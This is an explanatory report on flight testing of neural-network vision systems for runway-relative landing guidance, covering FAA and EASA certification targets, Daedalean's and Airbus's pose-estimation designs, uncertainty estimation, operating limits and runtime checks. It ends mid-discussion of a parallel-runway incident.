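# Flight testing of machine-learning vision for aircraft landing, taxiing and traffic detection

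## Landing aids, certification rules and the stages of a test campaign

Vision-based flight guidance uses cameras on an aircraft and software that interprets their images to find a runway, follow the painted line on a taxiway or detect other aircraft. The software extracts information from the images with a neural network trained on examples, an approach called learned perception. Manufacturers have been flying such systems since 2018, at times with regulators on board and well before any approval for airliners. Airbus launched ATTOL, its first project of this kind, in June 2018, and in June 2026 it still described its vision-based landing application as research and far from commercial certification.

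### What pilots rely on today

Airliners descending through cloud usually use the instrument landing system (ILS). Antennas beside the runway transmit two radio signals, one marking the extended centreline and the other a descent path of about three degrees. A cockpit instrument shows how far the aircraft is off each. At well-equipped airports, an autopilot can follow the signals to the ground. But each runway direction needs its own antennas, which must be bought and maintained, and many small airfields have none. Satellite guidance partly solves this problem. A GPS receiver computes the aircraft's position, and correction signals from a station at the airport or from another satellite make it precise enough for an approach.

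In good weather, the pilots of small aircraft often use neither. Under visual flight rules, they stay in visual meteorological conditions (a minimum visibility and a minimum distance from cloud) and judge the approach by looking at the runway. Nearly all crews taxi visually, following painted lines and signs. To keep aircraft apart, controllers and collision-warning equipment depend heavily on transponders, radios that transmit an aircraft's identity and altitude. Birds, many drones and some gliders do not carry transponders, so pilots have to see this non-cooperative traffic to avoid it.

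A camera needs no equipment on the ground. Engineers at Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre, gave this as their motive in *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, because an aircraft that is to land itself almost anywhere cannot rely on navigation equipment at every airport. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) argues that a camera also fails for different reasons than a satellite receiver, since jamming, false signals and satellite outages do not affect it. Balduzzi and colleagues work for Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops a camera-based landing system, and wrote the report in a joint project with the US regulator. They also cite figures showing that 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing and more than 90% of accidents happen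 in visual conditions. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most private flying takes place in good weather.

An ordinary camera cannot see through fog. Daedalean designed its system for daylight and visual conditions, so it helps only when the pilot can already see the runway, not in the weather the ILS is meant for.

### Trained networks and their data

A computer receives an image as a grid of numbers. A neural network converts those numbers into an answer, such as the position of the runway's edges, through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses multipliers called weights, usually millions of them. To set the weights, engineers collect images for which they know the right answer, often because a person has marked it, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's answers are close to the right ones. Acubed's engineers rejected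 the older method of writing explicit rules for finding edges and stripes because it was too brittle outside controlled surroundings.

A network with millions of weights can memorise its training images and then fail on a runway it has not seen, a problem engineers call overfitting. Developers therefore split their images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare candidate networks. They do not use the test set until they have chosen a network, because a set they consult repeatedly effectively becomes training data. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a separate team should ideally build the test set.

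In symbols, let m measure how far the network's answer f̂(x) for an image x lies from the true answer y. The error on n known examples is

E_in = (1/n) Σ m(f̂(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and the quantity that matters for safety is E_out, the average of m over every image the camera could deliver in service. Nobody can measure E_out directly. Statistical learning theory offers bounds of this kind: with probability at least 1 − δ, E_out exceeds E_in by less than ε, where ε shrinks as n grows. The catch is that the examples have to come from the same mix of runways, light and weather as the flights to come, and for something as varied as images that is hard to show. A test flight to an unfamiliar airport amounts to one more test set, and a small one.

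The networks in these flight tests do not learn during flight. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" systems, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service, and it leaves the latter to research. Daedalean's network is a learned system, so landing at the same new runway five times does not improve it. A company can retrain its network on the ground with images from its flights, but earlier test results apply only to the version tested, and the FAA expects new safety evidence for each version.

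### Failure grades and probability targets

The two main regulators in this report are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The FAA, part of the US Department of Transportation, regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control in the United States. EASA certifies aircraft designs for the EU.

Certification starts from failure conditions, the ways a system can fail, and grades each by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. The FAA advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1B* defines the grades for airliners. A Minor condition gives the crew slightly more work, well within their abilities. A Major condition significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, and may injure someone. A Hazardous condition reduces the margins or adds to the workload so much that the crew can't be relied on to do their job accurately,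 or it causes serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew. A Catastrophic condition causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

The worse a failure's effect, the rarer the failure has to be. Each grade of effect has a target average probability per flight hour and a design assurance level, from A (strictest) to D, which sets how rigorous the development has to be. The targets for smaller aircraft, from the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), are looser. The levels below are typical for a primary system, which is the one that meets the requirement for a function, not its backup.

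| Aircraft | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single piston engine, up to 6,000 lb | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻⁴, C | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁶, C |
| Several engines or turbine, up to 6,000 lb | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁶, C | 10⁻⁷, C |
| Piston or turbine, over 6,000 lb | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁷, C | 10⁻⁸, B |
| Commuter aircraft | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁷, B | 10⁻⁹, A |
| Airliner | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁷, B | 10⁻⁹, A |

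For a catastrophic failure, the airliner target is a thousand times stricter than the one for a light single-engine aircraft. The gap comes from accident history. The FAA estimated that light singles had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility, from operational and airframe causes together. About a tenth of those accidents were traced to the aircraft's systems, which gives a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Dividing that rate equally among an assumed ten catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft gives 10⁻⁶ for each. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the airliner figure the same way, dividing one accident per 10 million hours by 100 failure conditions to get 10⁻⁹.

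A million hours is about 114 years of continuous flying, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. No test campaign comes close to either, and the FAA does not require one to. It considers the typical certification flight test too small a sample to support any probability values. Applicants instead make their case by analyzing the design, and use tests to support that analysis.

Besides showing that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently improbable, designers have to assume that any single element will fail, however unlikely that is, and show that the result is not catastrophic. Failures with a common cause count as a single failure. This matters for learned perception because two copies of the same network, viewing the same unusual runway through two similar cameras, would probably make the same mistake.

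### Why a trained network fits the rule book badly

Design assurance levels exist because software does not wear out. An engineer can estimate how often a pump breaks, but a programming mistake is present from the first day, and the defence against it is a disciplined process. The designer derives system requirements from what the aircraft has to do, then derives software requirements from those, and shows at every step that the lower level covers the one above. For conventional code, a reviewer can ask which requirement a line serves and which test exercises it.

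A neural network breaks that chain near the bottom, because a requirement such as "locate the left edge of the runway" does not correspond to any identifiable weight or group of weights. According to the FAA, the learned algorithm replaces the lowest-level requirements, and the designer can neither derive it from the level above nor check it against that level by reasoning. The agency also sees a similar problem for failure analysis, in which engineers list the ways a component can malfunction and trace the consequences of each, because a network's odd behaviour may not be identifiable in advance.

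Neural networks also fit awkwardly into the circulars' vocabulary. The circulars distinguish a failure, when something stops working as intended, from an error, such as a design mistake. Probability targets deal with failures, and development assurance deals with errors. A network that misreads a wet runway has no broken part or faulty line of code, but the fraction of wet runways it misreads behaves like a failure rate.

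The FAA expects its existing regulations to cover machine learning, because they require only that equipment perform its function and that its failures be acceptable. It considers the guidance on how to prove this for software and complex hardware inadequate. Regulators and companies have been developing a substitute called learning assurance, which is planned evidence that a trained network will perform as required on new data. This work is unfinished for the highest level, design assurance level A (DAL A). As recently as July 2026, the FAA published a research report titled *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026).

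### Permission to fly uncertified equipment

Developers need evidence from flights to get new equipment approved, so both regulators grant special permission to fly before approval. In the United States this is an experimental airworthiness certificate. The eCFR's *§ 21.191 Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* includes among its permitted purposes research and development, such as tests of new equipment, and showing compliance with the rules, for instance to obtain a supplemental type certificate, the approval to install new equipment on an already certified aircraft type. The operator may fly only for the stated purpose and may not run airline or charter services with the aircraft, according to the text of the rule in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates*. The FAA considers any further limitations it issues with the certificate to be part of it.

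The European equivalent is the permit to fly. EASA's *GM to Subpart P* reserves it for aircraft that can fly safely under defined conditions but do not meet, or have not yet been shown to meet, the airworthiness requirements. Britain has kept a version of the same rules, and the UK CAA's *21.A.708 Flight conditions* indicates that the conditions cover the route or airspace, the crew, who else may be on board, operating limitations and the test programme. A company with an approved design organisation can obtain the right to issue its own permits. EASA then requires procedures to ensure that the necessary inspections, tests and analysis are done before anyone approves the flight conditions.

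Both permissions require the aircraft to be safe under the stated restrictions, but neither is evidence that the network is accurate. For learned perception, meeting this requirement essentially means arguing that the aircraft stays safe when the network is wrong.

### From recording images to steering the aircraft

Test teams make that argument easier by gradually giving the network more influence. Campaigns tend to go through four stages, although one flight can serve more than one stage.

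In the recording stage, the aircraft carries a camera and a disk, and the crew fly ordinary approaches as usual. The physical hazards are those of any modification, such as a loose mount or wiring that interferes with the radios, and inspection and ground checks deal with them before take-off. Poor data is a less obvious problem. The recordings may cover only sunny days and a handful of runways, or the ground truth (the reference measurement for scoring the network) may be too coarse. Balduzzi and colleagues had only GPS to compare against in their flight tests and assumed an uncertainty of 10 metres in it. Nothing done in flight prevents such faults, but checks on the data afterwards catch some of them.

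In the next stage, the network runs passively. It processes images during the flight and a recorder stores its output, but nobody in the cockpit uses it, so errors affect only the log. Teams learn whether the onboard computer keeps up and whether glare blinds the camera. The results can make the system look better than it is, because a competent pilot keeps the aircraft on a sensible path, which gives the network easy images. Flying deliberately crooked approaches partly corrects for this.

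At the stage where the crew sees the system's output, the system only advises the pilot and cannot move the controls. Convincing but false guidance could still lead the pilot off course, and a new screen draws the pilot's attention away from the window. The main protection is good weather, which lets the pilot check the display against the runway and certified instruments. It also helps to have one person fly while others watch the output. In Daedalean's 2021 tests, a pilot from the avionics company Avidyne flew the aircraft while FAA staff on board observed the system's output.

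**Closed-loop flight with a safety pilot.** In a closed-loop test, the network's output goes to the autopilot or flight controls, so a wrong estimate moves the aircraft and changes the next image the network receives. A safety pilot watches and can take over at any moment, but has little time to do so near the ground. At 140 knots on a three-degree path, an airliner 30 metres up is about eight seconds from the runway, and the pilot has to notice the error, decide and recover within that time. Teams can add a safety margin by rehearsing in a simulator, limiting how far the system may move the controls, and setting a height below which the safety pilot disconnects it at the first doubt.

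## How a camera image becomes landing guidance

Without the ILS's radio signals, a camera-based system has to work out the aircraft's deviation from the glide path from the shape of the runway in an image. In Daedalean's Visual Landing System, as Balduzzi and colleagues describe it, a detector finds runways in the image, an extractor measures the shape of the selected one, a pose converter uses that shape to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway (its pose), and a filter smooths the result over time. The detector and the extractor use neural networks, and the rest is conventional software.

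### From the full frame to a small crop

A forward-facing camera takes six frames per second, each 3,000 by 4,096 pixels. The detector's neural network draws a box around anything in the frame that looks like a runway and gives each box a confidence score. It sometimes misses a runway or boxes something else in a single frame, so a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame. The tracker estimates how the camera has moved, predicts where each box should appear next, and matches new detections to the predictions. A runway can be selected only after several detections, and the tracker drops it after too many frames without one. The pilot or the flight plan then determines which runway is used.

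The system enlarges the box around the chosen runway to three times its size, which takes in some of the surroundings, and rescales the contents to 128 by 128 pixels. The extractor's network, which has about 2.25 million weights, takes this crop and outputs six numbers describing the runway's outline. A fixed formula converts these numbers and the runway's width, which comes from a database, into a pose. After filtering, the software subtracts the chosen glide angle from the measured one. If the pilot has chosen 3.0° and the aircraft is at 3.2°, it is 0.2° too high. The height and glide angle need a small correction if the runway isn't level, so the database also supplies its slope.

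### Six parameters instead of four corners

A pose has three numbers for position and three for orientation, so the image has to provide at least six independent measurements. Daedalean's engineers chose these:

- the horizontal and vertical position of the vanishing point, where the runway's two sidelines would meet if they continued to the horizon (two numbers)
- the inclination angle, which describes how far the scene tilts in the image
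- the left-right angle, between the two sidelines
- the bisector angle, which gives the direction of the line midway between them
- the threshold distance, in pixels, from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway

Broadly, the vanishing point shows where the aircraft's nose is pointing, and the inclination shows its bank angle. The left-right and bisector angles give height and sideways offset, and the threshold distance then gives the distance to the runway.

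The height calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a level camera is at height h above the extended centreline of a runway of width W. A point on a sideline at distance z appears f·(W/2)/z to the side of the vanishing point and f·h/z below it, where f is the focal length in pixels. Dividing one by the other cancels both f and z, so the slope of the sideline in the image depends only on width and height. If α is the left-right angle,

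h = W / (2 tan(α/2))

For a 30-metre-wide runway seen from 105 metres up, α is about 16°. Overestimating it by 1° lowers the computed height by about 6 metres. From 300 metres up, the same error lowers the computed height by about 45 metres, because α is much smaller.

Each of the four runway corners has two image coordinates and is easy for a person to mark, but Balduzzi and colleagues give two main objections to using them. Trees or weather can hide a corner, and the near corners leave the picture once the aircraft crosses the threshold. A small error in one corner can also change the angle between the sidelines, and so the estimated height.

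The second objection is weaker than the first. The height depends on the angle between the sidelines whichever parameters the network outputs, and in Daedalean's sensitivity analysis, errors in the left-right angle still caused large height errors when the aircraft was far away and high. The six parameters do let the network estimate a sideline's direction from its whole visible length, without locating its ends. In the same analysis, distance, height and glide angle were very robust to errors in all six parameters when the aircraft was within a kilometre of the runway and flying aligned with it.

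The six numbers also determine the runway's outline in the image, so the display can draw that outline over the camera picture. If it lines up with the real runway, the pose is correct as long as the database is. A pilot can therefore check the output without knowing how the network works. But from two kilometres away, a 30-metre-wide runway spans less than one degree of the view, and a pilot could easily overlook an outline error that corresponds to a height error of several metres.

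### Why the system needs the runway's width

No inspection of the outline can reveal a wrong width in the database. One camera measures directions, and directions alone do not fix size. A runway 30 metres wide and 2 kilometres away has the same apparent width as one 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres away. For a threshold seen straight ahead, with an apparent width of w pixels, the distance is

d = f · W / w

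The camera provides w, and calibration provides f, but W has to come from somewhere else. The same holds for the whole position:

(distance, sideways offset, height) = W × g(six image parameters)

where g does not depend on the runway's size. Any percentage error in W becomes the same percentage error in all three.

Suppose a runway is 30 metres wide but the database lists it as 28.5 metres, which is 5% too small. An aircraft 2,000 metres from the threshold on a 3° path is 104.8 metres up, but the system computes a distance of 1,900 metres and a height of 99.6 metres. The glide angle is the arctangent of height over distance, so it is still 3.0° because both values are 5% too small. The aircraft's computed orientation does not change either.

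So a pilot who follows only the angle stays on the right path. The error does affect functions that depend on metres. Software that starts the flare (the final raising of the nose before touchdown) at a computed height of 10 metres would start it at a true height of about 10.5. The angle is exactly right only if the system measures it from the threshold. If the aiming point is 300 metres further along the runway, an aircraft exactly on a 3° path and 500 metres short of the threshold would appear to be at 2.94°, because the error shrinks the computed height and distance to the threshold but not the 300 metres. These errors are small, but averaging over frames does not reduce them because they occur in every frame. Daedalean encountered a wrong width entry on one of its 2021 test flights.

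### Uncertainty in the image and in the model

The extractor outputs an uncertainty with each estimate, and Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image. A distant runway covers few pixels and haze blurs its edges, so even a perfect observer could not place the lines exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned, for example because its training images included few runways of a certain kind.

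The network learns to estimate the first kind during training, although nobody labels images with the right uncertainty. For a single parameter, the training program minimises

log σ + (error)² / (2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation that the network predicts. Predicting a small σ and then making a large error is expensive because of the second term. Predicting a large σ every time is expensive because of the first. On average, the cheapest σ is the typical size of the error for images of that kind. The real system does this for all six parameters together, so each network also outputs 21 numbers that describe the uncertainties and how the errors in different parameters go together.

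For the second kind Daedalean uses an ensemble, a group of networks that process the same crop. It has four members with the same design, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. Where the training data was plentiful, the four should agree. On an unfamiliar image they have more freedom to differ, and the size of their disagreement serves as the estimate of model uncertainty. The system averages the four answers and adds up the two kinds of variance:

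total variance = average of the four predicted σ² + variance of the four answers

If the networks estimate the left-right angle at 16.0°, 16.2°, 16.4° and 16.6°, each with a standard deviation of 0.3°, the combined estimate is their mean, 16.3°. The image contributes a variance of 0.09 and the disagreement between the networks adds 0.05, so the total standard deviation is √0.14, or about 0.37°.

Networks this similar can make the same mistake, and Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would have to examine whether the networks fail in different ways.

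The engineers tested the estimates by dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation. If the predictions were right, the results would have a standard deviation of 1. On the validation images it was between 0.51 and 0.73, depending on the parameter, so the ensemble overestimated its uncertainty. This surprised the engineers, who had expected four such similar networks to agree too closely and underestimate the uncertainty. They suggested that the training might be unstable, and proposed adding networks or rescaling the uncertainties afterwards.

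Those figures exclude one runway, where the errors were clearly biased. Results from an intermediate stage of training were quite different on unfamiliar runways. The table compares approaches that Daedalean kept out of training, first to a Florida runway that appeared elsewhere in the training data and then to runways absent from that data. If the errors follow a bell curve and the predicted uncertainties are right, about 68% of errors fall within one predicted standard deviation.

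| Parameter | Median error, known runway | Median error, unseen runways | Within one σ, known runway | Within one σ, unseen runways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 1.0 px | 2.9 px | 70% | 49% |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 1.3 px | 16.8 px | 54% | 23% |
| Inclination angle | 0.4° | 0.9° | 85% | 70% |
| Left-right angle | 0.4° | 1.7° | 75% | 22% |
| Bisector angle | 0.5° | 1.0° | 88% | 78% |
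| Threshold distance | 1.8 px | 17.3 px | 63% | 27% |

The ensemble was too cautious on average, but on unseen runways it was overconfident about four of the six parameters, most of all the left-right angle, which determines the height. For an aircraft 105 metres above a 30-metre-wide runway, the height formula converts the median error in this angle to a height error of 2 to 3 metres on the known runway and about 10 metres on unseen runways. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some features of its training runways and needed data from more runways.

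### Combining successive frames

Six times a second, the pose converter produces a new and somewhat noisy pose. Daedalean smooths these with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a measurement when the relation between them is not a straight line. The filter predicts the next pose from a simple model of an aircraft on its descent. When the next measurement arrives, it moves the prediction part of the way towards it. How far depends on the two uncertainties:

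new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

Here P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. If the predicted height is 100 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the measured height is 106 metres with a standard deviation of 4 metres, then K is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, and the new estimate is 101.2 metres. Its standard deviation is about 1.8 metres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement.

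If the network had reported a standard deviation of 8 metres for the same measurement, the estimate would have moved only to 100.4. Uncertainties that are too large make the filter rely too much on its motion model, so it reacts late when the aircraft leaves the path, while uncertainties that are too small make it follow bad measurements.

The filter could also have used inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, or the pilot's control inputs. Daedalean left both out so that the guidance would depend on the camera alone, although this made the filter's prediction cruder.

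Balduzzi and colleagues compared three ways of handling the network's output in simulation, on a straight approach and on a curved one that strayed about 200 metres to each side. Without a filter, modest errors in the image parameters produced very noisy estimates of height and sideways position on the curved approach. A two-second moving average reduced the noise but left some outliers. The Kalman filter left no large outliers on either approach.

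The simulated errors were easier to filter than real ones, however. The simulation drew a new random error for every frame and based the size of those errors on validation results that excluded the badly handled runway. Real errors persist from frame to frame because consecutive images are nearly identical. On Daedalean's training approaches, two errors had to be roughly three seconds, or 18 frames, apart before they could count as unrelated. Averaging 18 frames would shrink the error by a factor of about four if the errors were independent, but with correlated errors it might hardly shrink at all. The Kalman filter also assumes independence. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a complete analysis would have to include the correlation or use a filter designed for it.

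### How Airbus's designs differ

Wayfinder, Acubed's autonomy project, used a more direct method during the ATTOL project. Its network is a heavily modified version of an object detector called SSD, with a shared set of layers that feeds several outputs. Some outputs draw boxes around runways and markings. Others estimate the distance to the runway and the deviations from the centreline and glide path, without using a geometric formula.

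To train the network, the engineers needed the correct distance and deviations for each image, which nobody can mark by hand. They computed these values from the aircraft's recorded position. They also used the same records to project the runways' known coordinates into the images and draw the boxes automatically. They had few real landings, so they trained the network on images from the X-Plane flight simulator.

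Distance estimates were typically within a few percent of the truth. The deviation estimates were less accurate, and Acubed said they needed more work. The glide path scale covers only ±0.7°, so an error of 0.1° is a seventh of the way to full deflection. The company reported that the network did surprisingly well on real images, but gave no figure.

The direct design gives up the visual check. The box around the runway can be correct while the glide path number is wrong, because the two come from different outputs. The design also still has the scale problem. Without the runway's width, the network can only infer the size from cues such as markings and surroundings. Acubed listed runway dimensions among the information it wanted to add.

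Later Airbus work also separates the network from the geometry, as Daedalean does, but uses the runway's four corners. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from Stanford University and Acubed. For each corner, the network scores the cells of a coarse grid and averages their positions, weighted by score, so the result can fall between pixels. On crops of 224 by 224 pixels from a public dataset, the mean error was 0.50 to 0.80 pixels, depending on the network. The same networks with a standard output layer had mean errors of 1.46 to 10.59 pixels. The predicted uncertainties were slightly too small, and the suggested correction is to enlarge them by about 20%.

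These errors are in pixels, and the resulting error in metres depends on how large the runway appears in the image. If the threshold is 20 pixels wide, misjudging its width by one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 5%. The figures also can't be compared directly with Daedalean's or Wayfinder's, because each team used its own images. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on a newer public runway dataset, notes that studies of vision-based landing typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator.

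Four corners give eight coordinates for six unknowns, so the coordinates are not independent, and a wrong set usually fits no possible pose. Daedalean saw this dependence as a drawback, but Valentin and colleagues at Stanford and Airbus use it to detect errors, with a test adapted from satellite navigation. Their software finds the pose that best fits the network's predicted corners, projects the runway's known corners back into the image, and measures the mismatch in units of the predicted uncertainty. If the mismatch is too large, the software rejects the frame. In one example, the test caught a prediction that placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When the researchers imposed the same error on all their validation images, the faulty cases were clearly distinguishable from the normal ones.

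Daedalean's six parameters contain no redundant information for such a test, since almost any six plausible numbers describe some pose. The test can also miss errors that shift all the corners together. For instance, a network that mistakenly detected a parallel runway of the same size would produce a consistent set of corners.

Passing the test also gives little information about how wrong the pose might still be. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) therefore compute a protection level in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*. This is a limit that the pose error should exceed only with a specified small probability, even if the test has missed a fault. The aircraft would use the camera's guidance only while this limit stayed below the largest error that is safe for the operation. The calculation requires assumptions about which kinds of fault can occur, because a fault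 that shifts all the corners consistently could be of any size. So far the researchers have demonstrated the method only on an illustrative runway example.

The most extensive data comes from Airbus. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes a corner-finding network trained on more than a million proprietary real images, taken by day and night between about six kilometres out and touchdown. The pose calculation gives uncertain corners less weight. It can also take the aircraft's orientation from the inertial system, which leaves only the three position coordinates unknown, so two corners are enough. Another filter then combines the camera-based position with satellite, ILS, inertial and radio altimeter data.

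That filter also assumes independent errors, so the engineers process each image separately and do no smoothing in the vision system. This avoids adding correlation between errors but can't remove correlation that already exists. Daedalean's extractor also worked on single frames, and its errors still lasted for seconds.

Klushyn and colleagues focus on whether the predicted uncertainties are accurate and give no overall position error in metres. The predicted uncertainties matched the actual errors well in the image, but less well after conversion to metres, partly because small pixel errors grow unevenly at long range and partly because the calculation treats the camera's calibration as exact. On a foggy approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, in conditions unlike the training data, the network failed in several frames, and the predicted uncertainty did not consistently rise in those frames.

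## Operating limits and the checks that enforce them

A network's predicted uncertainty does not always rise when its outputs get worse, so developers also limit the conditions in which a crew may use the network. EASA calls this set of limits the operational design domain. Software checks as many of the limits as it can during flight and withholds guidance when a check fails.

### The limits of Daedalean's landing system

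Balduzzi and colleagues give these limits for a light aircraft flying under visual flight rules. Distances are in nautical miles (1 NM is 1.85 km). The right-hand column shows who or what can check each limit in flight.

| Quantity | Limit | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway threshold | 0.3 to 2 NM | Software |
| Height above the ground | 100 to 2,300 ft | Software |
| Glide angle | 2.5° to 8° | Software |
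| Lateral deviation from the centreline | less than 5° | Software |
| Heading relative to the runway | up to 30° off | Software |
| Pitch and bank | up to 20° and 30° | Software |
| Sun | more than 5° above the horizon | Software, from time and position |
| Visibility | at least 4 km | Pilot; software only indirectly |
| Runway database | runway listed, with width and slope | Software (whether the entry exists) |
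| Runway surface | hard, maintained, markings clearly visible | Pilot |
| Runway status | in use, not closed | Pilot |

The system also has no role in several situations:

- the last part of the approach and the touchdown
- the traffic pattern around an airfield, apart from the long final approach
- the choice between parallel runways, which the pilot or another system has to make
- approaches without engine power, on which it may perform poorly

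And it must never mistake a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway for a usable runway.

The ranges reflect typical private flying and keep the network away from hazards and from images it has seldom seen. Beyond 2 NM, the runway is so small in the picture that slight angle errors become large height errors. At 0.3 NM on a 3° path, an aircraft flying at 70 knots is about 100 feet up and 15 seconds from the threshold, so any closer the pilot has little time to correct a mistake. Ending the guidance there also keeps the system out of the flare, where an error in metres matters more than an error in angle.

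On approaches shallower than 2.5°, the aircraft clears obstacles by less and the runway appears as a thin strip in the camera image. Valentin and colleagues note that the pose calculation becomes sensitive to small pixel errors at low altitude. The upper limits on angle, offset and bank exclude unusual approaches, which are riskier to fly and therefore rare in the training data.

The sun limit is meant to rule out light too dim for the camera. Daedalean's camera has a fixed aperture and exposes each picture for at most 5 milliseconds, so its images darken before a pilot has trouble seeing. There is no limit on the sun's direction, so the sun may be 6° above the horizon and straight ahead, where it shines into the lens.

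The visibility limit of 4 km is slightly more than the greatest permitted distance of 2 NM (3.7 km), so a pilot at that distance can just see the near end of the runway. The far end, a kilometre or more further on, may still be hidden by haze, which leaves less of each sideline visible to the network.

### What software can measure

The software checks the position limits using a rough pose from satellite navigation and inertial sensors. An error of 10 metres hardly matters for this check. The software also uses the pose with the runway database to determine whether any runway could be in the image.

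This is a problem because one purpose of the camera is to provide guidance when satellite navigation fails. Without satellites, the inertial sensors can supply a rough position only for a while. After that, the software would have to use the camera's pose estimate to judge whether the aircraft is within the limits, and that estimate is least reliable when the aircraft is outside them.

No sensor on the aircraft measures visibility as a pilot experiences it, so the software uses properties of the image instead. Daedalean's requirements for the network that measures the runway's shape specify a brightness between 30 and 140, a contrast between 25 and 95, and a sharpness above 4.5, all of which conventional code can calculate. But dirt on the lens can lower the sharpness on a clear day, and a closed runway can be as bright and sharp as an open one.

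### The out-of-distribution score

Out-of-distribution detection is a run-time check that flags images unlike those the network was trained for. Besides the image measurements, Daedalean designed a check that uses the uncertainty of its four-network ensemble, which should rise when a crop is unfamiliar. The score is

score = ‖ Vᵢⱼ / (sᵢ sⱼ) ‖

where V is the 6 × 6 table of variances and covariances that the ensemble predicts for the six runway parameters, and sᵢ is the typical standard deviation of parameter i on the training images. Dividing by the typical values makes pixels and degrees comparable. The double bars stand for a matrix norm, which turns the 36 entries into one number.

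For a single parameter, the score is the squared ratio of the crop's standard deviation to the typical one. If the typical standard deviation of the left-right angle is 0.3°, a crop with a standard deviation of 0.37° scores about 1.5, and one with 3° scores 100. The software rejects any crop whose score exceeds a fixed threshold.

Choosing the threshold means trading missed anomalies against lost guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues mention a high percentile of the training scores as one option. At six frames per second and 70 knots, an approach from 2 to 0.3 NM produces about 520 frames. A threshold at the 99th percentile would reject about five of them even if every image resembled the training data. The 95th percentile would catch more strange images but reject about 26 frames. At the 99.9th percentile, the loss would fall to about one frame in every two approaches, but more strange images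 would get through. These are averages, and the rejected frames would tend to come in runs because consecutive frames look alike.

To test the score, Daedalean collected crops that its detector had wrongly marked as runways during flight. The scores of these crops were clearly separate from those of the validation images, although some false detections still passed. The team switched the detector off for the Florida test flights in March 2021 because it was unfinished.

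The test is easier than the name suggests. It shows that the score can be used to distinguish runways from other things, but not to identify an unfamiliar kind of runway. The validation images included runways absent from the training data, and the test counted them as normal, so a score that responded strongly to those runways would have done worse on the test.

The score also depends on the networks' own uncertainty estimates. Partway through training, these estimates were far too small for most parameters on runways the networks had not seen. Valentin and colleagues likewise note that their corner-finding network can be confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data.

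The score can also be too high for a familiar runway, because haze makes the runway's edges uncertain even when the four networks agree. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest using only the disagreement between the networks. That would keep haze from raising the score, but the check would then depend entirely on four similar networks failing in different ways.

### Validity flags and withheld guidance

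Every output of the landing system comes with an uncertainty and a validity flag. A monitoring function determines whether to show guidance, based on the uncertainty of the estimates and the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Other functions monitor the sensors and the image, test the components at power-up, and signal when the crew should abandon the landing because guidance has been lost.

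If the tracker loses the runway, the filter briefly extrapolates from the last pose. Each prediction without a new measurement adds uncertainty, so the estimate soon becomes too imprecise to use and the guidance stops.

A withheld output is safer than a wrong one as long as the pilot has another way to land. The dangerous case is a large error with a flag that still reads "valid", and Daedalean's system requirements include a target for how rarely this may happen. Satellite navigation has the same concept under the name hazardous misleading information. Bruvik and colleagues define its probability for a camera as

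P(|error| > ℓ and the test passes)

where ℓ is the alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation. To keep this probability within a budget, engineers list the possible faults and add up their contributions:

Σ P(fault) × P(|error| > ℓ and the test passes, given the fault) ≤ budget − risk from faults nobody monitors

Suppose one kind of fault affects one image in 1,000, the risk budget for it is one in 10 million, and nothing else adds to the risk. The test must then miss no more than one in 10,000 dangerous faults of this kind. If the fault actually affects one image in 100, the test must miss no more than one in 100,000.

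The fault rate of a learned perception system is hard to establish. How often a network misplaces a runway corner depends on the runway, light and weather, so a rate measured at one set of airports may be wrong at others.

### A parallel runway, a river and a wrong width

Three incidents from the Florida flights show that different kinds of checks are needed. At Vero Beach, the pilot was approaching the narrower of two parallel runways when the wider one came into view first. The system failed to lock onto the correct runway. Its uncertainty was very high, and it gave no guidance.

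That was the correct outcome, but a network could have followed the wrong runway with high confidence. Brightness, sharpness and the out-of-distribution score would not reveal the error, because the wrong runway is still a normal runway. A pilot could notice the error by seeing the outline around the wrong runway on the display.

A comparison with satellite navigation could also catch the mistake. The target runway is 23 metres wide and its neighbour is 32 metres wide. If the system measured the wide runway but used the narrow one's database entry, every distance would be 28% too short, so 2,000 metres would become about 1,440. If the two runways were equally wide, only the sideways position would be wrong.

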